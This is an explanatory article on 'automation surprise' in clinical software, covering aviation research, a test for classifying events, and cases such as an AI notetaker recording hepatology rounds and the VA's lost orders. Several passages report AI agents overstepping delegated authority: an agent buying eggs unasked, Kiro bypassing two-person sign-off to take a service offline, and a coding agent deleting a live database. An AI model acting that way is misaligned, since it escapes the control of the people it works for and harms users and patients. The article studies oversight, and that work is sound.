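# Automation surprise in clinical software: when clinicians find that an AI system has acted without their direction

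## What automation surprise means and where the idea comes from

An automation surprise occurs when users discover that an automated system has done something they did not expect, or has not done something they did expect. The idea developed mainly in the 1990s, when researchers were studying airline pilots whose cockpit computers could fly most of a route without further instruction. The same researchers saw similar problems among physicians using computerised devices in critical care. The idea matters again in hospitals and clinics because some AI software can now send a message or change a record without a clinician telling it to.

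In a hypothetical case, a family doctor opens a patient's electronic health record, the software in which the clinic keeps patient records and places orders, on a Thursday morning. She finds a message that went to the patient under her name on Tuesday evening. It tells him that his potassium is slightly high and asks him to come back for a second blood test in two weeks. The advice is sound, but she neither wrote nor approved the message. The clinic's inbox software, which she knows as a tool that drafts replies for her to edit, wrote and sent it.

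Nothing bad has happened, and the doctor might have written much the same thing herself, but this is still an automation surprise. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for the leaders of academic medical centres, treats the surprise as a safety event whether or not the action was correct, because a clinician who does not understand what the software may do cannot reliably oversee it. The guide provides no measurements to support this argument, but it is a good one, because the next message may be wrong and the doctor would be no better able to stop it.

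### The definition

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, combined their own studies of pilots with incident reports and accident investigations. They took the term "automation surprise" from a handbook chapter they had published with Billings in 1997, and used it for situations in which crews are "surprised by actions taken (or not taken) by the autoflight system", the computers that steer the aircraft and set its engine power.

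On their account, a surprise results from a gap between what users believe about the system and what is true of it, including how it is set up, what it is doing now and what it will do next. The gap can go unnoticed for a long time, and the surprise comes only when the system does something users did not expect. For the doctor, the gap opened on the day the clinic switched on automatic sending, which may have been months ago. The software acted on Tuesday and she found out on Thursday, so the detection delay, the time between an action and its discovery by someone able to correct it, was two days.

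Automation surprise can also come from an action the system did not take. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, reported a simulator study in which several pilots typed a new flight-path target into the computer but did not activate any function that would make the aircraft pursue it. They were then puzzled when nothing happened. Sarter and Woods thought these pilots were treating the computer like a colleague, who would have understood that a new target is also a request to go there. Similarly, a doctor might type "repeat potassium in two weeks" into the inbox tool and assume that it will book the test. The tool stores the note but books nothing, and she finds out when the patient turns up two months later with no result. An omission like this leaves no odd message in the record for anyone to notice, so it will often take longer to find than an unwanted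 action.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* limits the term to things that happened without the clinician's explicit direction, such as a message being sent, a form reaching an insurer, or a list changing. The older definition is better to work with because it also covers the missing blood test.

### When surprises are most likely

Woods and Sarter concluded that surprise is most likely when three conditions occur together. First, the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the people working with it. Second, there are gaps in those people's mental models, which are their beliefs about how the system works and what it will do. Third, the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and is about to do.

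All three are present in the doctor's case. In a sense, the practice manager had instructed the software months earlier by agreeing to a rule that once a routine test result has waited 48 hours without a reply, the software stops holding its draft for the doctor and sends it that evening. But nothing that anyone did on Tuesday told the software to write to this patient. The word "immediately" is important in Woods and Sarter's wording because almost every automated action can be traced back to some human instruction. It also matters that someone other than the doctor gave the instruction. Sarter and Woods had already noted that a system is harder to keep track of when several people can instruct it without the others' agreement, as they can in most clinics.

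Her mental model was that the tool drafts messages and she sends them. This was true of every message she had handled within two days, so her experience kept confirming it. Sarter and Woods found similar gaps in pilots' mental models when they asked twenty airline pilots to fly a simulated mission that included an aborted takeoff. Sixty-five per cent did not realise that the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust by computer, was active at that moment, so they did not disconnect it. Only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them later explained that he had followed standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. A few of the pilots who got it wrong could accurately describe the active settings in the debriefing. They had the knowledge but did not use it when they needed it, which is a problem for anyone planning a training course.

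Suppose the software gives feedback by changing a small label beside each message in the inbox from "Draft" to "Auto-send" when the 48 hours are up, and saves a copy of whatever it sends in a folder of sent messages. All the information is there, but a doctor who is seeing patients all afternoon has no reason to look in either place. Woods and Sarter distinguished the presence of data from observability, which is how easily a user can work out from the display what a system is doing and will do.

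The three conditions come from research on pilots, and it is unclear how far they apply to medicine. Woods and Sarter wrote that studies of physicians using computer-based devices in critical care had found the same kinds of patterns, and cited work on automated intravenous controllers in heart surgery, but they gave no clinical cases or rates. No large clinical literature has developed since. Asan and Choudhury (2021), in *Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence Applications in Human Factors Health Care*, reviewed eleven years of the main human-factors journals and conference proceedings and found 48 studies of health AI that met their criteria, most of them about users' perceptions, usability, workload and trust. The conditions are also a pattern that researchers drew from cases, so they do not yield a probability or serve as a scoring rule.

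Researchers also disagree about where the gap lies. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) describes two camps, one that explains surprises by what goes on in an individual's head and another that explains them by how people and machines make sense of events together. In the doctor's case, the first camp would ask what she should have known or checked. The second would ask how the practice manager, the vendor and the design of the inbox together left her with a belief that was no longer true. Woods and Sarter lean towards the second camp. They call these events breakdowns in coordination between people and automation, and warn that replacing "pilot error" with "designer error" is no progress.

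### Mode errors and systems that change their own mode

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it behaves, including how it responds to a given input. With Caps Lock on, for example, pressing the A key types "A" instead of "a". A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Woods and Sarter point out that this requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same action in different modes.

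The inbox tool has two modes for each message, drafting and sending. Suppose the doctor had opened the potassium message on Tuesday afternoon, deleted a sentence she meant to rewrite, and clicked "Close" so that she could finish it after her last patient. "Close" saves the draft in drafting mode, but suppose it sends the message immediately in sending mode. If she thought the tool was in drafting mode when it was in sending mode, the patient would get the message without the sentence she meant to rewrite.

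It was the timer, though, that put the message into sending mode. Woods and Sarter call this an indirect mode change, in which the system alters its own status and behaviour because of its internal logic, the conditions it senses, or how it processes an earlier input. Early cockpit automation changed mode only when a pilot told it to. Later systems, Sarter and Woods explain, also changed mode when the aircraft reached a preset target, or when the computers intervened to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe state. Users of such a system can't work out its current mode by remembering what they last did.

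The crash of an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 at Bangalore on 14 February 1990, which killed 92 of the 146 people on board, shows both problems in one chain of events. The aircraft had a descent mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft holds its speed by adjusting the angle of its nose. This mode is unsuitable for the last miles before a runway, where the engines need to supply varying power to hold the approach speed. Sarter and Woods list three ways a pilot could enter open descent. The ordinary way was to set a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob. The second was to pull the speed knob while "expedite" mode was active. The third required only selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was in its "altitude acquisition" phase, which the system entered automatically when the aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier.

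In their reconstruction, the last of these routes contributed to the accident. The indirect change was the system's move into altitude acquisition. The pilot, apparently unaware that the aircraft was so close to the earlier target, then selected a lower altitude, which in that phase also switched the aircraft to open descent, and the engines went to idle. According to *Airbus A320-231*, the account of the accident by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the speed then fell from the intended 132 knots to 106 before the crew saw that they would hit the ground short of the runway and pushed the thrust levers forward. An automatic protection had begun to raise the thrust at about the same time, but the idling engines did not have enough time to build up power. Sarter and Woods put the crew's discovery at ten seconds before impact.

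The two accounts place responsibility differently. The FAA attributes the loss of speed to several incorrect mode selections by the crew. It adds that the idle setting could persist because the flight directors, which show pilots steering guidance, were still on during a visual approach that did not need them. Sarter and Woods ask instead how a routine entry could have such a consequence and how the crew could miss it. Both accounts can be right about the facts, but they suggest different remedies. Woods and Sarter say bluntly in their later paper that retraining people does not remove a vulnerability created by the system's complexity.

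### Why people notice the behaviour before the display

The A320 did show its mode, with the words for idle thrust and open descent in a strip along the top of each pilot's main display. The case is typical of those Woods and Sarter studied, in which crews generally discovered their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from displays of the automation's status. They noticed when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) analysed 234 pilot reports. In 64 per cent of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed.

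Part of the reason is that people look at a status display when they expect it to change, and someone with a mistaken mental model does not expect a change. The indications were also small, coded and scattered over several displays, so pilots had to know where and when to look. "Changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it," one pilot told Woods and Sarter. Pilots had also lost other clues. On the A320, for example, the thrust levers stay still while the engine power changes, so pilots cannot feel the change through the levers. A wrong setting may also have no visible effect until long afterwards.

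The system's behaviour comes at the end of the chain, so people who learn of a problem that way have less time to correct it. By the time the aircraft is visibly too low, the crew has already lost some of that time. If the doctor had seen the label change on Tuesday afternoon, she could have stopped the message with one click. On Thursday she can only send a correction to a patient who may already have acted on what he read.

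In one respect the doctor is worse off than the pilots, who were inside the aircraft when it behaved unexpectedly. If an AI system sends a message to a patient, she learns of it only if the patient mentions it, a colleague asks about it, or she happens to open the right record. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, see a similar limit in the older research. That research dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, and with displays they could reread, whereas an AI agent may already have acted on someone's files or accounts, or on another person.

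### What automation surprise is not

People most often need to distinguish automation surprise from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper, describes clinicians who accept the system's guidance and stop looking for evidence to confirm it, an effect reportedly strongest when the guidance is that a case is normal. These clinicians know what the output was and trust it too much, whereas the doctor with the potassium message did not know on Tuesday evening that the software was doing anything.

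The word "omission" causes some confusion because it appears in the literature on both automation bias and automation surprise. *Deciding with the machine*, a 2026 nursing paper, describes a novice nurse who delays reporting a patient's subtle deterioration because the system has not flagged anything. The nurse's omission is an example of automation bias. In an automation surprise, it is the system that fails to act, as with the blood test that nobody booked.

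An ordinary software fault is a departure from what the makers or the clinic specified. If a corrupted identifier had sent the potassium message to a different patient, that would have been a fault, and whoever discovered it would also have had an automation surprise. In the constructed case there was no fault, since the 48-hour rule worked exactly as the practice manager had agreed. Woods and Sarter found that cockpit designers routinely answered evidence of trouble with "performed as designed." That may well be true, but it does not settle whether a surprise took place. Faults are also harder to distinguish from intended behavior with AI than they were with autopilots, because nobody can write down in advance everything a system should do with an ambiguous instruction. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives an example that it does not count as a malfunction: inbox software with permission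 to route messages infers, while doing so, that a result needs follow-up, and drafts a message to the patient that the clinician never asked for.

A wrong recommendation also differs from automation surprise, because it appears on a screen where a clinician can reject it. The potassium message was a surprise even though its advice was good. A dosing tool that proposes double the proper dose gives bad advice, but it has not acted without the clinician's knowledge. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, similarly distinguishes between harm that spreads from incorrect recommendations and harm that arises in the interaction between people and AI, and it puts automation bias in the second group.

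A single event can fall into more than one of these categories. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and in 10 per cent the result was unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. These cases combine a wrong recommendation with automation bias, but they involve no automation surprise because the machine only produced a reading. Suppose instead that the inbox tool shows the doctor a bundle for approval, with a reply to the patient and, underneath, an order (an instruction in the record for a test, medicine, referral or other care). She reads the reply, finds it fine as usual, and approves both. A week later she finds an order she does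 not remember placing. Automation bias explains the approval, and the discovery is an automation surprise. An investigator who records only one of them will probably fix only part of the problem.

### From advising to acting

For most of its history, clinical software gave advice. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of research, describes earlier decision support as narrow and largely rule-based: checks for drug interactions, dosing aids, and alerts when a value crossed a threshold. Some systems could automatically block a dangerous prescription, but they usually left complicated decisions to a person. Such software can be wrong, or produce so many alerts that staff ignore them, but it has less scope for automation surprise because most of its outputs change nothing until a clinician acts on them.

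An AI agent is an AI system that carries out steps itself, such as sending a message or writing to a record, instead of only giving advice. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) sorts medical agents into three levels. At the lowest level, the agent answers queries and fills in templates, and a clinician confirms every decision. At the middle level, it breaks a task into parts and uses other software tools, but a clinician reviews its output before any clinical action. At the highest level, it runs a whole clinical workflow with minimal oversight and calls on a human for exceptions. All such schemes use two kinds of supervision. Under approval before action, often called "human in the loop", a person must agree to each action before it takes effect. Under review after action, or "human on the loop", the system acts and a person checks later. The doctor believed she was working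 under approval before action, but the clinic had moved her to review after action for messages older than 48 hours without telling her there was anything to review.

When an AI system only gives advice, a clinician can catch a mistake before it reaches a patient, but when the system acts on its own, the mistake reaches the patient, the insurer or the record first, and the clinician may catch it only afterwards. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* therefore treats the delay between action and discovery as the safety variable to watch, and predicts that it will grow with the system's autonomy. A clinician needs to know how often an advisory system is right to use it well, and to supervise an agent she also needs to know what it can do and under which settings.

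Wang and colleagues give the best evidence on that last point, though none of it is specific to clinics. They analysed 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and concluded that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how an organisation has configured the agent, not only on the underlying model. In one case from July 2025, a company founder's coding agent deleted a live database, and the founder learned of it only when the deletion was complete. The researchers also found all twelve of their types of failure at both low and high autonomy, which suggests that limiting software to giving advice does not by itself make it safe. More autonomy changed the form a failure took, how far it reached, and whether anyone could reverse it. More capable software does not obviously make supervision easier, either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates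 an old finding about automation, that the more capable a system is, the harder it becomes for a person to step in reliably, especially in the rare cases that most need it.

Accounts conflict on how far medicine has adopted software that acts without clinicians' direction. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, healthcare agents provide only tightly bounded assistance, even in administrative tasks and documentation, and fall well short of their marketing. "We don't like autonomy here," one participant said. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide, describes hospitals already using software that submits requests for insurers' approval without anyone triggering it, and inbox tools that in some configurations send replies to patients, but it doesn't give the number of hospitals that use such software. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* judged in July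 2026 that no current system fully reached its top level, which means running a whole clinical workflow from end to end. That judgement is easier to reconcile with the guide than the interview study is, because an automation surprise can come from a much smaller action.

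## Deciding whether an event is an automation surprise

An action as small as sending one message can be an automation surprise, so anyone who collects reports of surprises in a hospital will soon have many different kinds. Some will describe faults or bad advice, some will describe a colleague's actions, and some will come from clinicians who forgot a setting they had agreed to. Four questions, asked in order, help to sort these reports. The questions follow from the definition of automation surprise, but nobody has yet tested whether two investigators using them would reach the same answers.

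Before deciding whether an event is an automation surprise, an investigator should choose which person and which action to consider. The same action can surprise one person and not another, and the person who matters most is usually the clinician responsible for the patient or the task. A single event can also contain several actions, and the answer may differ for each.

### Four questions

1. Did the software act, or fail to act? Software acts when it changes something outside its own screen, such as a patient's inbox or the medication list, without a person carrying out that step. If a clinician read a suggestion and carried it out, the software only gave advice. If she was waiting for an action that never came, the event is an expected action that never happened, and the investigator needs to find out why she expected it.
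2. Did anyone authorise the action, and who? The answer should be a named person with authority over the matter who agreed to this kind of action. If there is no such person, the action was unauthorised.
3. Did anyone tell the responsible clinician? Telling the practice manager or the IT department doesn't count. If nobody told her, the action was authorised but unannounced.
4. Did the clinician notice? If a notice reached her and she missed it, the action was announced but unnoticed. If she clicked to approve the action without taking in what it was, she approved it unread.

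If someone told the clinician, and she noticed and understood, the event is not an automation surprise, however badly it turned out.

| Kind of surprise | Example with the inbox tool | What to look at first |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | The clinic lets the tool sort messages, and it writes to a patient | The tool's access |
| Authorised but unannounced | The practice manager switches on automatic sending and tells no doctors | How the clinic announces changes |
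| Announced but unnoticed | An email about automatic sending arrives among forty others | The form and timing of the notice |
| Approved unread | An order sits beneath a reply in the same bundle, and the doctor approves both | The approval screen, and how many approvals she faces |
| Expected action that never happened | The tool stores "repeat potassium in two weeks" and books nothing | What the screen led her to believe |

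The potassium message was authorised but unannounced, because the practice manager had agreed to the 48-hour rule and nobody told the doctor. The vendor might point to the small "Auto-send" label as a weak argument that the message was announced but unnoticed. The label appeared only after the 48 hours were up, on a message the doctor had no reason to open. A fair rule is to count a notice only if a clinician would have come across it in her ordinary work.

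The order of the questions matters because a failure at one step often makes the later questions irrelevant. For example, a better label is of little use if nobody should have allowed the action. An investigator should still record all four answers, because many events involve failures at more than one step.

### What counts as authority

People will probably argue most about the question of authority, because software often has technical permission to do things nobody meant it to do. The taxonomy that Wang and colleagues built from their 695 incidents helps here. Of its twelve overlapping "failure modes", five arise while the agent is working, four arise once something has gone wrong, and three develop over long use.

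In one of these modes, "boundary violation", an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated, even if the settings allowed it. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find cheap eggs nearby, but it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Similarly, a clinic that lets a tool route messages has not authorised it to write to patients, even if the tool's login makes that possible.

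Another mode, "overextension of delegated authority", covers permission that outlives its purpose or spreads to new tasks. In December 2025 Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited the elevated access of an engineer who had assigned it a bug fix. That access let it bypass a rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A hospital could have the same problem if an agent works under a consultant's login. The record might then show a consultant's signature on an order that no consultant had considered. An investigator should therefore ask whether a person decided that the software should take the action, and whether that decision still applied, rather than rely on the fact that the system allowed it.

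The taxonomy also distinguishes failures that nobody detects from failures that people see too late to stop. A coding agent at one company deleted the main database and its backups in about nine seconds, so watching it would not have helped. The answer to "did the clinician notice?" should therefore include when, because a doctor who sees a message just as it is sent can no more stop it than if she had found it an hour later.

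None of the twelve modes specifically covers an action that failed to happen. Wang and colleagues worked from publicly reported incidents, and they warn that such records rarely include failures that organisations caught internally or that nobody noticed. A missed booking is seldom reported publicly, but it may be one of the more common surprises in a clinic, so the test needs a separate category for actions that failed to happen.

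### The notetaker at hepatology rounds

On 23 September 2024, the AI notetaker Otter.ai joined an Ontario hospital's online hepatology rounds, a meeting where physicians discuss patients with liver disease. It recorded the meeting without notice, then emailed the people on the invitation a summary and access to a transcript. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario described the incident in *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter sent to the hospital on 27 October 2025.

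The Otter.ai account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. While he worked there, he had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation. The meeting therefore stayed in his personal calendar. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device, and the tool used the calendar entry to join the meeting.

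The software clearly acted, since it joined the meeting, recorded it and sent an email. Its actions were unauthorised because the physician, who had given it access to his calendar, had no authority over the hospital's meetings, and the hospital had never approved the tool. Nobody had told the people in the meeting about the tool, and the hospital learned of the recording from the email. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* describes the tool as the physician's agent, which attended rounds that he no longer attended.

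The event may have surprised him too. Scassa points out that people often don't know all of a tool's functions or its default settings. He may have authorised the access without realising that Otter.ai would join every meeting in his calendar. In that case, the recording was an unauthorised action from the hospital's point of view, but for him it was closer to something he had approved without reading.

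The transcript included seven patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. The email went to people on the meeting invitation, but some headlines got the recipients wrong, including HR Reporter's *AI bot sends confidential info to Ontario hospital patients*. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. In December, the hospital sent a letter about the breach to five of the seven patients. The other two had died.

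The hospital cancelled the tool's invitation, blocked similar tools on its network, and rewrote its training and its policy on acceptable use. Staff must now check the list of participants for unapproved AI tools before they discuss patients. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario asked for further steps:

- The hospital should itself ask Otter.ai to delete the patients' information. It had left this to the former physician, who never replied to the request.
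- It should delete the email from the hospital accounts of the 12 people who had left, and follow up with any who had received it at an outside address.
- It should change its breach protocol so that the privacy office contacts outside companies directly and at once.
- It should make clear that staff may not use personal devices for hospital work such as meetings.
- It should audit how it handles departures, so that all access ends immediately, including calendar invitations.
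- It should require a virtual lobby for every online meeting about patients, with the host admitting each participant by hand.
- It should check its oversight of AI notetakers against the commissioner's guidance, and add to its policies that privacy breaches can bring financial penalties.

The commissioner also suggested using the incident in staff training and asked for a progress report by 27 January 2026. Most of these steps deal with authority or cleaning up, which fits an unauthorised action. The lobby looks like the most useful step for preventing a repeat, because someone has to decide whether to admit each participant, whereas the instruction to check the list works only if someone remembers to. But a host who has to admit dozens of people in the first two minutes of a meeting may let them all in without reading the names.

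### The false diagnosis in London

A healthy man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening in London, although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the error to a summary in his medical record marked as the work of "Annie", an AI tool from the company Anima Health. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis around that time, but the summary described chest pain and probable angina, and recorded type 2 diabetes along with medicines and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

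Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), called the incident a one-off human error. He said a staff member who summarises incoming documents had spotted and corrected the mistake, but was distracted and saved the original version. He also said the software only suggests codes and a summary, and a person must review every document before filing it.

On this account, the summary fails the first question of the test. The software gave bad advice, and a person filed it by mistake. The summariser had read the text closely enough to correct it, so this was not an unread approval either. The software saved what it was told to save, although the summariser wrongly believed that the right version was in the record.

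The invitation is harder to classify. Nolan presumes that it resulted from the false summary, which is likely but not established. If a screening system found the diabetes entry and sent the invitation without anyone deciding to, the action was automated, and it surprised both the patient and the nurse who saw him the next day. But it was also authorised, because the health service intends to invite people with diabetes, and the system would have worked properly, though on false information.

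The case is therefore a doubtful example of automation surprise, although it is a clear example of harm from an AI summary. The staff knew what the tool did, so the practice needed a more accurate summary and a screen that made it harder to save the wrong version. If the tool had done something they didn't know about, the practice would have needed to tell them more. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. That seems a better guide to prevention than "one-off", since the slip would have done no harm if the draft had been accurate.

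The patient and the nurse found the error while going through his record together at a routine blood test. This may be typical. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* covers a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, that patients are often the ones who notice errors in notes by AI scribes, which transcribe and summarise consultations. An investigator who asks only whether the clinician noticed an error will miss cases where the patient did.

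### The orders that nobody received

The largest well-documented clinical case of this kind involved an electronic health record rather than AI. In October 2020, a hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to switch to a new record system from Cerner, later Oracle Cerner. By June 2021, the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, according to VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a report by the department's Inspector General.

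At a VA hospital, a clinician placing an order had to choose a location from a drop-down list that included locations that did not match the order. If she chose one of those, the system accepted her signature and showed the order as successful, but put it in a holding list called the "unknown queue", which hospital staff could not see. The clinic or laboratory that was supposed to act never received the order.

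By the test, this was an expected action that never happened. The clinicians had strong reason to expect it, because the screen had displayed it as under way. In the hospital's previous system, an invalid order triggered an alert and clinicians could not sign it, so they had also learned to treat an order they could sign as valid.

Accounts differ on who authorised the queue. According to documents Oracle Cerner produced, a VA leader approved it in January 2020. That leader and the leader's supervisor both told the inspectors they had not known about it before the switch, and the VA office in charge of the project could not produce the email that supposedly recorded the approval. Even if the leader did approve the queue, the clinicians signing orders were not told about it.

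A radiology technician reported the problem four days after the switch, when patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. The next day the company's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. Fixing the problem took much longer. The system did not warn clinicians about unmatched locations until February 2022, and staff could not list the queue's contents themselves until March. At a meeting in June 2022, a VA official said the queue held an average of 28 orders. Inspectors had found 522 in it that morning.

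VA reviewers made 1,286 assessments of individual events and found that 149 had harmed patients. They classed 95 of these harms as minor, 52 as moderate and two as major. In one of the major cases, a clinician had ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. Nobody scheduled it, and the patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and was hospitalized. The Inspector General relied on the reviewers' data without independently verifying them.

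The VA's Deputy Secretary disputed parts of the report, arguing that the main reason for unfulfilled orders was human error, such as mistakes in data entry, and that the 8,531 radiology orders should not have counted because they were not really unfilled. Some radiology staff could find those orders in a separate list, but the VA OIG answered that staff still had to sort out each one. The other 2,512 orders are less contested, and are still a great many for one hospital in about eight months. The argument about human error is less persuasive, since the system offered clinicians the wrong choices and then confirmed them.

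### Whether a harmless surprise is a safety event

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, the April 2026 guide for academic medical centres, claims that an automation surprise is a safety event in itself, even if the system's action was correct.

The best argument for counting harmless events as automation surprises is that they can share causes with accidents. Woods and Sarter saw the same breakdowns between pilots and automation in simulators, in routine flights and in accidents. On routine flights, the breakdowns mostly had no serious consequences, because conditions left room for error or someone corrected the problem in time. Occasionally, a breakdown coincided with other trouble, such as fatigue or an unusual situation, and contributed to a disaster. If that is right, studying the harmless cases is a way to learn about the dangerous ones without waiting for an accident.

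*Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work* traces the idea that near misses and accidents have common causes to the accident researcher H. W. Heinrich in the 1930s, and describes it as widely accepted in aviation and nuclear power. Medicine has less evidence for it. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* cites support from railways but treats the question as still open for health care. The unknown queue is at least one clinical example. The missing scans that patients asked about in the first week looked like a scheduling nuisance, but the same mechanism also lost the order for psychiatric follow-up.

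Most surprises will be harmless. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) surveyed 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. In 90 per cent of the cases they described, the aircraft never entered an undesired state, and only one case involved damage. If clinicians had surprises as often, a hospital with a thousand of them would have about 3,000 surprises a year, far more than it could investigate properly.

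Whether an event is a surprise also depends on who sees it. The potassium message surprised the doctor but would not have surprised the practice manager. People can also be surprised by behaviour they understand. One pilot in the Dutch survey described an aircraft turning back towards an earlier point on its route. The pilot said it was clear why this happens, but "a fraction of a second you are still surprised". Counting that as a safety event seems excessive. Conversely, a clinician who does not know what the software is supposed to do may never be surprised by it.

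Colleagues' actions can also surprise clinicians. If another doctor in the practice had answered the potassium result while she was busy, the first doctor might have been just as startled on Thursday, but nobody would have filed a report. This is partly because a colleague is qualified to give the advice, is accountable for it, and can explain it. The comparison doesn't entirely excuse the software, because if a colleague stopped a patient's blood thinner and told no one, most hospitals would want to know, even if stopping it was the right decision.

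The guide's claim is therefore sound if "safety event" means something worth reporting and sorting, but too strong if it means something that always needs a full investigation. The VA's own rules include a useful category in between, the "close call," defined as an event that could have harmed someone but did not, whether by chance or because someone stepped in. One can decide whether a correct action is a close call by asking whether the same mechanism could have harmed the next patient. The potassium message qualifies because the 48-hour rule would have sent the draft whether or not it was correct.

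### Whether a surprise shows that oversight is wrong

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* also makes the stronger claim that a surprise is a sign that the hospital designed its oversight for a system with less autonomy than the one it has.

This describes the potassium case exactly. The doctor supervised the tool as if it only wrote drafts, but the tool the clinic was running also sent them. The finding by Wang and colleagues that configuration shapes failures also gives the claim some support, because organisations configure, among other things, how much an agent does between points of human involvement.

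The real clinical cases fit less well. The Ontario hospital had never adopted Otter.ai, so it had no oversight of the tool that could fail. The main cause was an invitation that stayed active after someone's job had ended. The unknown queue was a holding list with almost no meaningful autonomy, and the problem was a false confirmation on the screen. In the London case, according to the NHS, a person reviewed the document as the rules required and then saved the wrong file.

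A surprise can also have ordinary causes unrelated to the design of oversight. A locum who starts in June won't have seen the announcement the clinic made in May. A doctor may be surprised in November by a setting she switched on herself in March. A fault can make well-supervised software do something that nobody planned. The causes also vary among pilots, whose automation is much better understood. Of the 213 pilot reports in which Trippe and Mauro could identify what set off the surprise, 66 per cent involved pilots' own mistakes in operating the automation, and technical systems apparently triggered 24 per cent. In about half of the cases that began with a pilot's mistake, the pilot had been trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control.

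In the Dutch survey, by contrast, 63 per cent of the pilots blamed a system malfunction, 24 per cent a wrong input and 19 per cent their own lack of knowledge. *Models of Automation Surprise* interprets many of the supposed malfunctions as misunderstandings, on the grounds that aircraft systems are very reliable. This interpretation may be right, but it means the figures depend heavily on who explains the event, as will a classification based on a clinician's first account of a surprise.

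Systems with little autonomy can also cause surprises. Wang and colleagues found 38 incidents in which people could not tell what an agent was doing, had done or was about to do, split equally between low and high autonomy. In one low-autonomy case, an Amazon Alexa speaker recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple learned of it when the employee told them. The counts don't measure how common such events are, because they come only from public reports.

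A single surprise is a good reason to check whether oversight matches what the system can do, but it doesn't prove a mismatch. Repeated surprises are stronger evidence. If three doctors who joined the clinic at different times all find messages they did not send, forgetfulness and turnover are poor explanations, and the likely one is how the clinic set up its supervision.

### Why an absence of surprises proves little

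A hospital that takes a year without surprises as evidence that its oversight is about right is making a worse inference than the guide's, because an event is a surprise only if somebody finds out about it. Staff at the Ontario hospital learned about the recording only because Otter.ai emailed them. If the physician had chosen a setting that sent the summaries only to him, assuming the tool had one, the breach of privacy would have been just as serious, but the hospital would have counted no surprises.

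Actions that never happen are even harder to find. The VA's safety reviewers rated the unknown queue as very difficult to detect. It came to light because patients phoned about their scans, which patients won't do if they don't know that a doctor has ordered a test.

Reporting systems miss a lot as well. The study of emergency departments cites a report by Wagner and colleagues that found almost no overlap between the events staff reported and those reviewers found in patient records. Research on pilots raises a similar concern. In the Dutch survey, 89 per cent of pilots said they had noticed their latest surprise themselves, and none said that air traffic control had. But controllers noticed first in 63 per cent of the 35 reports of unexpected course changes that Trippe and Mauro examined. The two studies collected different sorts of events, so both figures may be accurate. Doctors, however,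 usually have nobody monitoring them the way controllers monitor pilots on radar.

People can also stop forming expectations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reviews evidence of "approval fatigue", in which users who face a stream of permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also describes experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. Someone in that state is rarely surprised, because she no longer compares what happened with what she intended. The evidence comes mostly from programmers and other users outside medicine, but a doctor with eighty messages to approve before lunch is in a similar position. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* makes the same point about clinicians who almost never reject what an AI system proposes, which may be because the software is very good or because they have stopped reading.

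Uneventful use can weaken supervision. Wang and colleagues' collection of incidents includes the fatal crash of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months and praised it in videos. On the last trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

For the same reason, a hospital should be careful about comparing clinics by the number of surprises they report. A clinic that starts reading its sent messages every Friday will probably report more surprises than one that never reads them, even though the first clinic's patients will be safer.

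## Deciding which actions need a clinician's approval first

A clinic can prevent some surprises by deciding in advance which of the software's actions must wait for a clinician's approval. In the potassium case, the practice manager agreed to a rule about old drafts. The rule let messages go to patients without a doctor's approval, although nobody had decided to allow that.

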